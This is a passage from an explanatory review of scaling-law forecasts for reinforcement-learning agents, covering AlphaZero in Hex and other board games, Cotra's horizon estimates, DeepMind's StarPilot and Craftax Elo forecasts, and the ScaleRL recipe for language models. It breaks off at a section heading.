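DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a larger Gato, so the forecasts about its size and abilities remain unsettled. The forecaster who doubted that anyone would build a hundredfold version has been right so far. A later commenter on the forum was confident that Google's Gemini would be the scaled-up Gato. Gemini handles several kinds of data in one model, but it played games poorly until SIMA 2's developers trained it on gameplay.

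Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported that its smaller models that learn from recorded movements stop improving with more training, while those above a certain size continue to improve. This is the company's own account. If it holds more widely, a small proof of concept in robotics could make the method look worse than it is, since extra data would seem useless until someone tried a bigger network. Pearce and colleagues saw almost the opposite in their Gato-like design, where small models needed so much compute to level off that the researchers couldn't fit the curve in their preferred way. The two results come from different data and networks, so a size threshold found in one robot model may not apply to another.

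## Board-game agents: predicting strength on larger boards

The imitation studies enlarged the network or the amount of training while the game stayed the same. With board games, researchers can also forecast from an easy version of a task to a harder one. Jones's experiments with Hex are one of the clearest successes of scaling extrapolation for agents that learn from reward. Later work found similar curves in other board games, but in two games the largest agents played worse than smaller ones.

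### How AlphaZero learns

All of these studies use AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for two-player games in which both players see the whole board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, mainly those to which the network gives high probabilities, and produces better move probabilities than the network alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better games to learn from. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program,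 after four hours on thousands of processors. It learns each game separately, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### Hex from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9

In Hex, players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The rules are the same on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. For each board, he looked at the best Elo rating that any agent reached with a given amount of compute. Each agent learned only one board size, so his forecasts predict how well a new agent trained on a larger board will play, not whether an agent from a small board can play there.

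Perfect play has a rating of 0 on every board, and weaker agents have negative ratings. Between random and perfect play, Jones's fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log<sub>10</sub> C − 430 × n − 4,400

C is the training compute in FLOP, and n is the number of cells along one side of the board. Ten times the compute adds 510 points, and each extra cell along the side takes away 430. An agent therefore needs about seven times as much compute (10<sup>430/510</sup>) to make up for one extra cell along the side.

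Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much compute perfect play on the 9 by 9 board requires. Setting Elo to 0 and n to 9 gives

log<sub>10</sub> C = (4,400 + 430 × 9) / 510 ≈ 16.2

so C is about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The same sum for the 8 by 8 board gives 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The formula also covers agents that fall short of perfection. With 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, the best 9 by 9 agent should have a rating of about −620, which means winning roughly 3% of its games against a perfect player.

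These numbers come from a fit to all seven boards, so they describe results that Jones already had. He also made forecasts by fitting only the smaller boards and predicting the larger ones. The predictions improved as he included more boards, but he shows the errors only in a chart. Each forecast for the next board up covers a fairly short distance, a factor of seven in compute. Seven small boards are weak evidence for predictions about 19 by 19, which is ten such steps beyond 9 by 9 and by the formula would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 14 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

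Two of Jones's summary figures also don't match his fit. He writes that each increase in board size quadruples the compute needed to do better than random play and adds 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play, but his fitted parameters imply about a doubling and about 270 points. His sevenfold figure for the compute needed for perfect play does follow from the parameters. Jones cautions that such smooth behaviour may be unique to Hex.

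### Trading training for search

AlphaZero can also use more compute while playing, by searching further before each move. In Hex, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended these experiments and found that the exchange rate between training compute and search depends on how strong the agent is. For weak agents, ten times the training compute could replace about 40 times the search, but for strong agents it took about 40 times the training compute to replace 13 times the search. Agents within 500 points of perfect play could not improve further with a larger network alone and needed more search. A forecast of an agent's strength therefore has to specify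 how much search the agent may use as well as how much training it gets.

Some writers have applied the Hex result to language models, which can also use more compute when answering a question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones to support the claim that using ten times the compute to answer is often equivalent to increasing training compute by between half an order of magnitude and a full one. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, studied language models directly and estimated that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute to answer. The estimate is based on a test of graduate-level science questions, on which one group of models used 1.6 million tokens to match the performance that models with ten times the training compute reached with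 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the estimate of 1.4 looks too high.

A factor of 14 is close to Jones's 15, but this may be a coincidence. Each token takes less compute in a smaller model, so token counts don't measure compute directly. The benefit of extra tokens also varied widely between tasks. On a scientific programming test, the larger of two OpenAI models gained five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

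### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles and must rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. Neumann and Gros trained every network size six times with different random seeds and rated over 2,000 agents, mainly by having them play one another.

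They converted Elo ratings into playing strength, γ, using Elo = 400 × log<sub>10</sub> γ. A log-linear law in Elo is then a power law in strength. If strength grows as C<sup>α</sup>, an agent with compute C<sub>1</sub> should beat one with compute C<sub>2</sub> at a rate of

P = 1 / (1 + (C<sub>2</sub> / C<sub>1</sub>)<sup>α</sup>)

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two agents' compute. The table gives the exponents, including Neumann and Gros's conversion of Jones's slope for Hex. The last column applies the formula to an agent with ten times its opponent's compute.

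| Game | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Win rate with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | not given | 1.3 | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 70% |

Connect Four and Pentago have almost identical exponents, although a Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288. Neumann and Gros took this as a hint that whole classes of games might share exponents. They couldn't explain why Hex doesn't match these two games, although Jones had made his Hex networks deeper as well as wider. The mismatch matters when using one game's slope to predict another's, because a thousand times the compute adds about 1,530 Elo points in Hex but only 660 in Connect Four.

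The two exponents for a game also determine the best network size for a given amount of compute. In Connect Four, strength grows as N<sup>0.88</sup> with the number of parameters, N, if training continues until the agent stops improving. It grows as C<sup>0.55</sup> with compute, C, if the network is always the best size for its compute. The best N therefore grows as C<sup>0.55/0.88</sup>, or about C<sup>0.62</sup>. This predicts that the best network will be about four times as large with ten times the compute, and the sizes of the best agents matched the prediction well.

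Neumann and Gros extended the line to DeepMind's original AlphaZero and found that its network may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train it. They didn't train a network of that size to check, and they acknowledge that chess and Go are much bigger games and that AlphaZero used a different type of network. A small network also has an advantage when time is limited because it can search more positions per second.

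Elo was a much better guide to progress than prediction error. As the networks grew, their Elo ratings rose steadily, but the error in their win estimates on random Connect Four positions with known correct values changed little, first falling and then rising. The choice of positions may have been the reason, since larger networks made smaller errors when the same researchers later used positions from the agents' own games.

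### When larger networks played worse

Oware is an African game in which players sow seeds around a board of 12 pits and capture their opponent's seeds. In an earlier paper, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neumann and Gros had reported that Oware's scaling trend was consistent with those of Connect Four and Pentago. In further experiments, they found that the trend held only up to a certain network size, beyond which agents became weaker. They first suspected that the cause was the network's input, which represented the board as counts of seeds rather than ones and zeros.

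Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different cause, based on which positions come up most often. In Connect Four and Pentago, players add pieces to an empty board, so games start alike but end in a vast number of ways, and the most common positions are openings. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same few positions. For example, two kings can stand on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but endings make up more than 80% of the positions a little further down the ranking.

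Networks tend to learn common positions first. A small Oware network has room for little more than the openings, while a large one can learn the endings too. Knowing the endings adds almost nothing to playing strength, because so few moves remain near the end of a game that the search can find the right one without the network.

The large networks also forget what they learned about openings, which can hurt their play. In the largest Oware network, the error on openings fell early in training and later rose again, while the error on endings kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the right answers for openings change during training. Whether an opening is winning depends on how well both sides play afterwards, so its value shifts as the agent improves, while an ending that is nearly decided keeps the same value. A large network may settle into a state that fits the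 many stable endings, and relearning the openings would make it less accurate on some of those endings.

This explanation fits the Oware measurements, but it isn't proven. Removing late positions from the training data, the obvious first fix if endings were the cause, did not solve the problem. The researchers reply that early and late positions may only roughly match what a network learns. The pattern was also harder to see in Checkers.

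Whatever caused the reversal, ratings rose steadily until it happened, so forecasters would have seen no sign of it in the smaller networks. The agents hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings got higher ratings. A larger network can also represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the fault lay in the training. Developers might be able to fix it, but success would depend on changing the method as well as on scale.

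### Why board games are easy to forecast

Hex has the same rules and goal on a 9 by 9 board as on a 3 by 3 board, so a win means the same thing throughout the experiment. Exact rules also make search possible, because the program can simulate thousands of moves before playing one. An agent that sends emails or runs laboratory equipment can't undo its actions, so without a good simulator it may not be able to trade training for search.

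Researchers can also use perfect play to interpret a flat curve. The Connect Four curve levelled off when agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, so it had reached the limit of the game. Nobody knows what a perfect score would be for writing software or doing scientific research, so a forecaster who sees progress slow on these tasks can't easily tell whether performance is near its maximum or the method has stopped working.

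In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, so games stay close enough for the agent to learn from them. By contrast, DeepMind had to build a filter to find suitable tasks for the XLand agent. Elo ratings also work for single-player games, but those games don't get steadily harder as the agent improves.

Having a single number for the difficulty of the task helped Jones most. He could order seven boards by size, fit a formula and predict the result on the next. Most tasks differ in many ways at once, and an obvious measure of difficulty, such as the number of available moves, can be misleading. Pentago, with its 288 moves, followed the trend up to nearly perfect play, but Oware broke it even though a player there never has more than six. Even fixed rules and an opponent that improves with the agent don't guarantee that a larger agent will be better, since Oware has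 both.

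## StarPilot and Craftax: fitted curves tested at 10 and 100 times the compute

A board game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which makes its players easy to rate. In most other environments, an agent plays alone for points, and its total per episode, called the episode return, can jump or stall even while the agent learns steadily. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, reaching the end of the level earns a bonus worth as much as destroying ten enemies. An agent that usually dies just before the end therefore needs to improve only slightly for its return to jump. Similarly, a language model's progress can look sudden when each answer is scored only as a whole.

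Two studies tried to find a steadier measure. Hilton and colleagues rated agents by the compute needed to match them. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Elo ratings in an October 2026 study. They then tested their forecasts on agents trained with 10 and 100 times as much compute as the agents used to fit the curves.

### Compute as a measure of skill

Hilton and colleagues start with a family of networks that differ in size but train in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train any network in the family to that agent's return.

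Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training an agent to average 10 points in StarPilot takes at least 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and training one to average 15 takes at least 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Any agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, even if it is an oversized network that took 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to train. Going from 10 points to 15 doubles intrinsic performance because the minimum compute required doubles.

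The researchers trained agents on StarPilot and two other games with program-generated levels, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. Once they left out the earliest part of training, the same formula fitted all of them:

I<sup>−β</sup> = (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>α<sub>N</sub></sup> + (E<sub>c</sub> / E)<sup>α<sub>E</sub></sup>

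I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment. The rest are fitted constants. The first term on the right shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as E grows, so increasing only N or only E brings diminishing returns, as it does for language models.

The formula also implies that the best network size for a given amount of compute C grows as C<sup>α<sub>E</sub>/(α<sub>N</sub>+α<sub>E</sub>)</sup>. This exponent ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across the environments, compared with about 0.5 in a careful measurement for language models. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values, partly because they took snapshots from the same training runs instead of tuning a separate run for each amount of compute.

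Intrinsic performance can't forecast a score that no agent has reached yet. Suppose nobody has used more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train an agent. An agent trained efficiently with 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP will have an intrinsic performance of 10<sup>18</sup> by definition, but nobody knows how many points that is. The formula can only forecast how quickly other networks will reach scores already seen. In StarPilot, it implies that an infinitely wide network would match the largest real one after about half as many steps.

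Two of the environments had a measure that did follow a trend of its own. In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for collecting a coin and nothing otherwise. The ratio of failures to successes followed a power law, falling to between a third and two fifths of its value with each tenfold increase in compute. An agent that failed on 20% of levels would be expected to fail on 8% or 9% with ten times the compute. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo followed a trend well except among the strongest agents, which may have been approaching a ceiling.

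### Task length and the cost of training

The digit-labelling task let Hilton and colleagues study how the cost of training depends on how far ahead an agent has to look. At each step, the agent sees a random digit and earns 1 point for the right label. Its answer has no effect on the digits that follow. The researchers nevertheless made the learning algorithm credit each answer with some of the points earned afterwards, over a horizon of h steps. Those later points are pure noise, and their variance is

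¼ × (h + 1/h − 2) × (variance of the reward at one step)

The variance of the noise from later rewards is zero for a horizon of 1 and about 64 times the variance of a single reward for a horizon of 256, the longest tested. Averaging over more examples cancels this noise, and doubling the variance doubles the number of examples required. The total number of examples needed should therefore be a fixed amount that depends on the difficulty of the task, plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The experimental results roughly matched this, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

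The fixed part greatly affects forecasts. Suppose training takes 1 million steps plus 20,000 for each step of horizon. Increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the total by only 18%, from 1.02 million steps to 1.2 million. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the total almost tenfold, from 21 million to 201 million.

This result bears on a well-known forecast. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. Her main formula is

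training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. The model needs K × P<sup>α</sup> data points, where K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience that make up one data point.

Cotra applies the formula to a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second and an effective horizon of one hour, which gives

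10<sup>11</sup> × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

or about 70 times the compute used for GPT-3. With an effective horizon of one second, the same model would take 3,600 times less. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. For transformative AI, she worked with three ranges.

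| Range | Median effective horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP |

Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative system would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, and telling which of two similar models learns better might take a comparable amount of experience.

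She also gives several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can reward steps that tend to lead to later success, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long task may also consist mostly of short skills. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

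The digit experiment suggests that the training needed grows less than proportionally with the horizon, at least until the horizon is long enough for the fixed part of that training to become negligible. But the experiment leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard, because the agent gets a reward at every step and never has to discover a long sequence of actions to earn one. A participant in the forum discussion *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws* made both points, and concluded that whether the paper should raise or lower someone's estimate depends on what they previously expected.

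Other results from the same study support Cotra's use of a large multiplier. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on digits. The exponents are a bigger problem for her method. A network a thousand times larger needs about 5,600 times the compute if the best network size grows as C<sup>0.8</sup>, but about 32 million times if it grows as C<sup>0.4</sup>. Both exponents are within the range that Hilton and colleagues measured, and Cotra had to extrapolate over far more than a factor of a thousand.

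*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each phase of a language model's training separately, rather than using a single horizon for all of it. The first phase has a horizon of one token, and later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one. The suggestion was untested when it appeared. Cotra's forecast also had a problem unrelated to horizons. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute.

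### How DeepMind fitted its curves

Zheng and colleagues wanted to forecast an agent's performance and its best network size and training settings. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a much harder game.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-dimensional survival game with nine floors, the first above ground and the last for a final battle. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights 19 kinds of creature and looks for the ladders that lead down. A program generates new floors and shuffles the effects of the potions for every attempt. The game has 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a maximum of 226. The designers first made every achievement worth 1 point, but agents usually died soon after entering the dungeon below the first floor and learned to stay out of it. The shape of a return curve in Craftax therefore depends partly on how many points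 the designers gave each achievement.

Zheng and colleagues tuned the training settings first because a badly tuned large network can score lower than a well-tuned small one. The two settings that mattered most were the batch size (how many observations the algorithm averages over in each update) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). At each of several budgets from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, they tried all 196 combinations of seven batch sizes, seven learning rates and four networks. Luck can affect which combination scores highest, so they repeatedly resampled the runs, recorded the best combination each time and fitted power laws to all the recorded combinations.

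They then fitted these laws to results at budgets of up to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and used them to choose settings for 10<sup>17</sup>. In StarPilot, the chosen settings gave an average of 32.0 points, and the best settings in the search gave 32.3. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8.

To find the best network size, the researchers trained networks of four to eleven widths at each of six compute budgets from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, with ten random seeds for each. Within a budget, larger networks saw fewer frames. Performance peaks at an intermediate size because the smallest networks have too little capacity and the largest get too little experience. The researchers fitted a parabola to the results at each budget and took its peak as the best size and performance for that budget.

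They measured performance with the single-player Elo described earlier, in which the agent with the higher return on a level wins it. The league contained the final agent from every training run, and each pair competed on 1,024 levels reserved for testing. An agent that acts at random has a rating of zero.

For Craftax, the best size in FLOP per frame came out as

M = 0.53 × C<sup>0.43</sup>

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, this gives about 7.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP per frame. Dividing the budget by that figure gives about 128 billion frames, close to the 135 billion that the eventual run used. The exponent for StarPilot was almost the same, 0.44. In both games, with ten times the compute, the network should be about 2.7 times as large and train on nearly four times as many frames.

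Zheng and colleagues fitted the size law to budgets of up to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and tested it at 10<sup>18</sup>. In Craftax, the predicted network size was only 3% off. In StarPilot, the predicted network was 31% too large, but its rating was only 8 points below the best network's. A forecaster can therefore get the size somewhat wrong with little loss in performance.

### The forecasts and the results

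The performance laws also come from budgets between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP:

StarPilot: Elo = 240.97 × log<sub>10</sub> C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 223.86 × log<sub>10</sub> C − 1,987

For StarPilot at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, log<sub>10</sub> C is 19, so the forecast is 240.97 × 19 − 3,186 ≈ 1,392. The table gives the published forecasts, which differ slightly from values calculated this way because the printed coefficients are rounded.

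| Game and compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | −40.8 |
| Craftax, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | +44.5 |
| StarPilot, 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | −80.2 |
| Craftax, 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | −80.9 |

At 10 times the compute, one forecast was slightly too high and the other slightly too low. At 100 times, both were about 80 points too high. An agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the actual agent on 61% of levels, compared with 50% if the two were equally good.

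These forecasts were good compared with those in the earlier cases. Between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the laws predicted gains of 482 points in StarPilot and 448 in Craftax, and the agents achieved a little over 80% of each. Forecasts based on episode return were much worse. A log-linear law for return fitted the smaller StarPilot agents well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller agents.

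The errors look larger in terms of compute, because Elo rises so slowly that 80 points correspond to more than a doubling of compute. According to the fitted laws, about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP should have been enough to match the StarPilot agent trained with 10<sup>19</sup>, and about 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> enough to match the Craftax agent. Someone who used these laws to decide how much compute to buy for a particular rating would have needed at least twice as much.

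The Craftax curve may also have been flattening. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the network whose size the law had picked scored 2,062.8. Its counterpart at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP scored 123 points more, which is 55% of the 224-point gain that the slope predicts. In StarPilot, the gain was 210 points out of a predicted 241. But Zheng and colleagues trained only one configuration per game at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, with ten random seeds, so better settings or a better network size might have closed some of the gap. We can't tell from their results whether the trend was bending or the tuning had become less accurate.

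Both slopes are close to Connect Four's 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute and less than half of Hex's 510. They are below the reference slope of 400 in *When Agents Slow Down*, so playing each level ten times and keeping the best score would in principle gain an agent more points than training it with ten times the compute.

### A record score in Craftax

The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, or about 122 of the 226 points. The best previously published score was 20.6%, from 2024. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames and the old one on 4 billion, so the comparison shows what more compute and experience can achieve but not that the new method learns more from each frame. Playing 135 billion frames would take about 850 years at the game designers' pace of five steps per second. One designer completed every achievement in a single run after roughly five hours of play,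 although he knew the game thoroughly and could pause to think before each move.

The Elo law didn't predict the 54.0%, because a rating of 2,267 can't be converted into a number of achievements. In early 2026, a forecaster could not have used the Elo curve to tell whether an agent would pass the halfway mark in Craftax, and the return curve would have been misleading.

Earlier results would have suggested that more training was of little use. In 2024, Matthews and colleagues trained their best agent, which had a memory, for a billion steps. It mastered most of the basic achievements, and its score still seemed to be rising at the end, but training it for ten billion steps barely helped. None of their agents made progress on the two hardest groups of achievements.

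Zheng and colleagues also used a simple learning algorithm and a network with memory, but they enlarged the network along with the amount of experience and adjusted the settings for each budget. Their best agent at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP scored about 29% of the maximum, already above the old record. The flat curve of 2024 was therefore a limit of one particular setup. Inferring a method's ceiling from a single network trained for longer is risky, though the two studies differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most.

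In both games, agents are tested on new levels from the same generator that made the training levels. The forecasts therefore cover only how well an agent will play a game it has trained on, not how well it would play a different one. The largest runs were also small, using about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute.

### When a smaller network overtook a larger one

The smooth Craftax trend starts at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. At smaller budgets, Zheng and colleagues found that the better of two network sizes changed twice. The larger network performed better at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and the larger again at 10<sup>15</sup>.

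They attribute this to the game's rules. On most floors, the player must defeat at least eight enemies before the way down opens. On the first floor, it is open from the start, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight first, which is an easier way to earn points. With more training, they learn to reach the dungeon, which earns more points, and stop fighting on the way.

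A language model needs more capacity as training goes on because it has to keep predicting the kinds of text it has already learned while it learns new ones. The Craftax agents were replacing fighting with another skill, so they could reuse the capacity that fighting had taken up. A larger network had little advantage during this switch, while a smaller one saw more frames for the same compute.

The achievements that agents unlocked fit this explanation. Up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, they had begun to enter it and to avoid fights. Two years earlier, Matthews and colleagues had similarly noticed that their strongest agent became worse at defeating zombies, which appear only on the first floor, as it spent more time underground. Still, Zheng and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture.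 They could test it by locking the first way down until the player has defeated eight enemies, as on the other floors, and checking whether the reversal disappears.

They compare the reversal to ray interference, a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) identified in agents that learn from reward. Ray interference has two causes. First, improving one skill can make another skill that shares the same network worse. Second, an agent that is bad at something rarely gets the experience it needs to improve.

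Schaul and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small problem in which an agent faces one of two situations, each with a different correct action. If the agent picks the correct action with probability J, the size of the reward-based update is proportional to J × (1 − J). In supervised learning, where the agent is always told the correct answer, it is proportional to 1 − J. When J is 0.01, the reward-based update is a hundred times smaller (0.0099 versus 0.99). Learning the first situation also pushes the agent towards the wrong action in the second. By the time it has mastered the first, it may almost never get the reward in the second, so its progress stops for a long time.

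In larger versions of the problem, agents went through several such plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network or when the agent learned from correct answers instead of reward. This is another reason trends from language models may not carry over to agents. It also means a flat stretch in a reward learner's curve may be followed by another rise.

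The small problem is only partly comparable to Craftax. Its agent keeps the first skill and learns the second slowly, whereas the Craftax agents gave up the first skill for the second. But in both cases, one source of reward holds back learning about another, and the curve depends on the order in which the agent learns the skills.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every environment, because the result depends on how a game's rules and rewards interact with the learning algorithm. Another algorithm might not show the reversal. Their evidence supports a milder conclusion, since the reversal was confined to a narrow range of compute and the overall trend continued beyond it. But they dropped the 10<sup>14</sup> budget from the Craftax fits because of the reversal, and they could do so only because they already had results from larger budgets. A forecaster whose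 largest agents had trained with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP would have seen smaller networks pulling ahead and could reasonably have advised against building bigger ones.

More switches could occur at larger scales. Below the first floor, agents have to defeat enemies to go deeper, so they will need the fighting skill they dropped on the way to the dungeon.

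## Reinforcement learning on language models: predicting a long run from its start

Zheng and colleagues drew their curves for StarPilot and Craftax from hundreds of separate agents, each trained from scratch. This would be too expensive with large language models. Developers instead take one pretrained model and train it further with reinforcement learning in a single long run, so they want to forecast its final performance early in the run.

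### Rewards from problems a program can check

This training uses problems whose answers software can verify, such as the final number in a mathematics question or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepMind's task filter for XLand dealt with much the same difficulty.

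The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over problems. Two models can have the same pass rate but differ in a way that matters later. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 50%, and so does one that solves every problem half the time.

A model answering a mathematics question is an agent only in a limited sense, because it may generate thousands of tokens but gets no response until the checker grades its answer.

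### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) looking for a training recipe whose results they could forecast, and named the resulting recipe ScaleRL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of another 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. They fitted the sigmoid introduced earlier to these pass rates, with starting rate R<sub>0</sub>, ceiling A, midpoint C<sub>mid</sub> and steepness B.

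For the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted ceiling A was 0.645. If the curve is right, further training on the same problems would never have lifted this model's pass rate above 64.5%. The model had made half of its possible gain by about 10,900 GPU-hours (C<sub>mid</sub>). B was 1.70, so late in the run each doubling of compute cut the remaining distance to the ceiling to about 31% of its previous value (2<sup>−1.7</sup>).

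The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. During this period the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes often stall or wobble. Leaving out data because they don't suit the curve is a little worrying, but the fitted ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues made the forecast from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores followed the predicted curve closely. The researchers give no single figure for the error, but refitting the curve to the whole run moved the ceiling only from 0.645 to 0.655. Three repeated runs of a smaller version differed by more than that, so they adopted a margin of ±0.02.

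The forecast succeeded, but the test was easier than it sounds. By the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The forecast improvement was therefore at most about 3 percentage points, even assuming a starting pass rate of zero, so predicting no further change would also have come close. Curves fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, remained accurate up to 45,000, again mostly on the flat part of the curve.

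The choice of formula mattered more. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid's estimate was far more stable, although the search for its ceiling covered only values between 0.45 and 0.80.

### What raised the ceiling

| Version | C<sub>mid</sub> (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
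|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model each raised the ceiling and delayed the midpoint. The first two looked worse than the basic version early on and overtook it later, so anyone comparing recipes after a short trial would have picked the wrong one. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

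When Khatri and colleagues tested changes to a basic recipe, the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling, as did the numerical precision mentioned earlier. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or rescale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. But when the researchers took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling, including those with the old loss function or the old precision. The ceiling seems to depend on the whole recipe, so a component that raises it in one recipe may do nothing in another.

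The curve also doesn't account for runs that break down. At the smaller batch size, training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from failed this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

The curve measures only the pass rate on 1,000 test problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, this pass rate kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stalled.

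### Two curves that start alike

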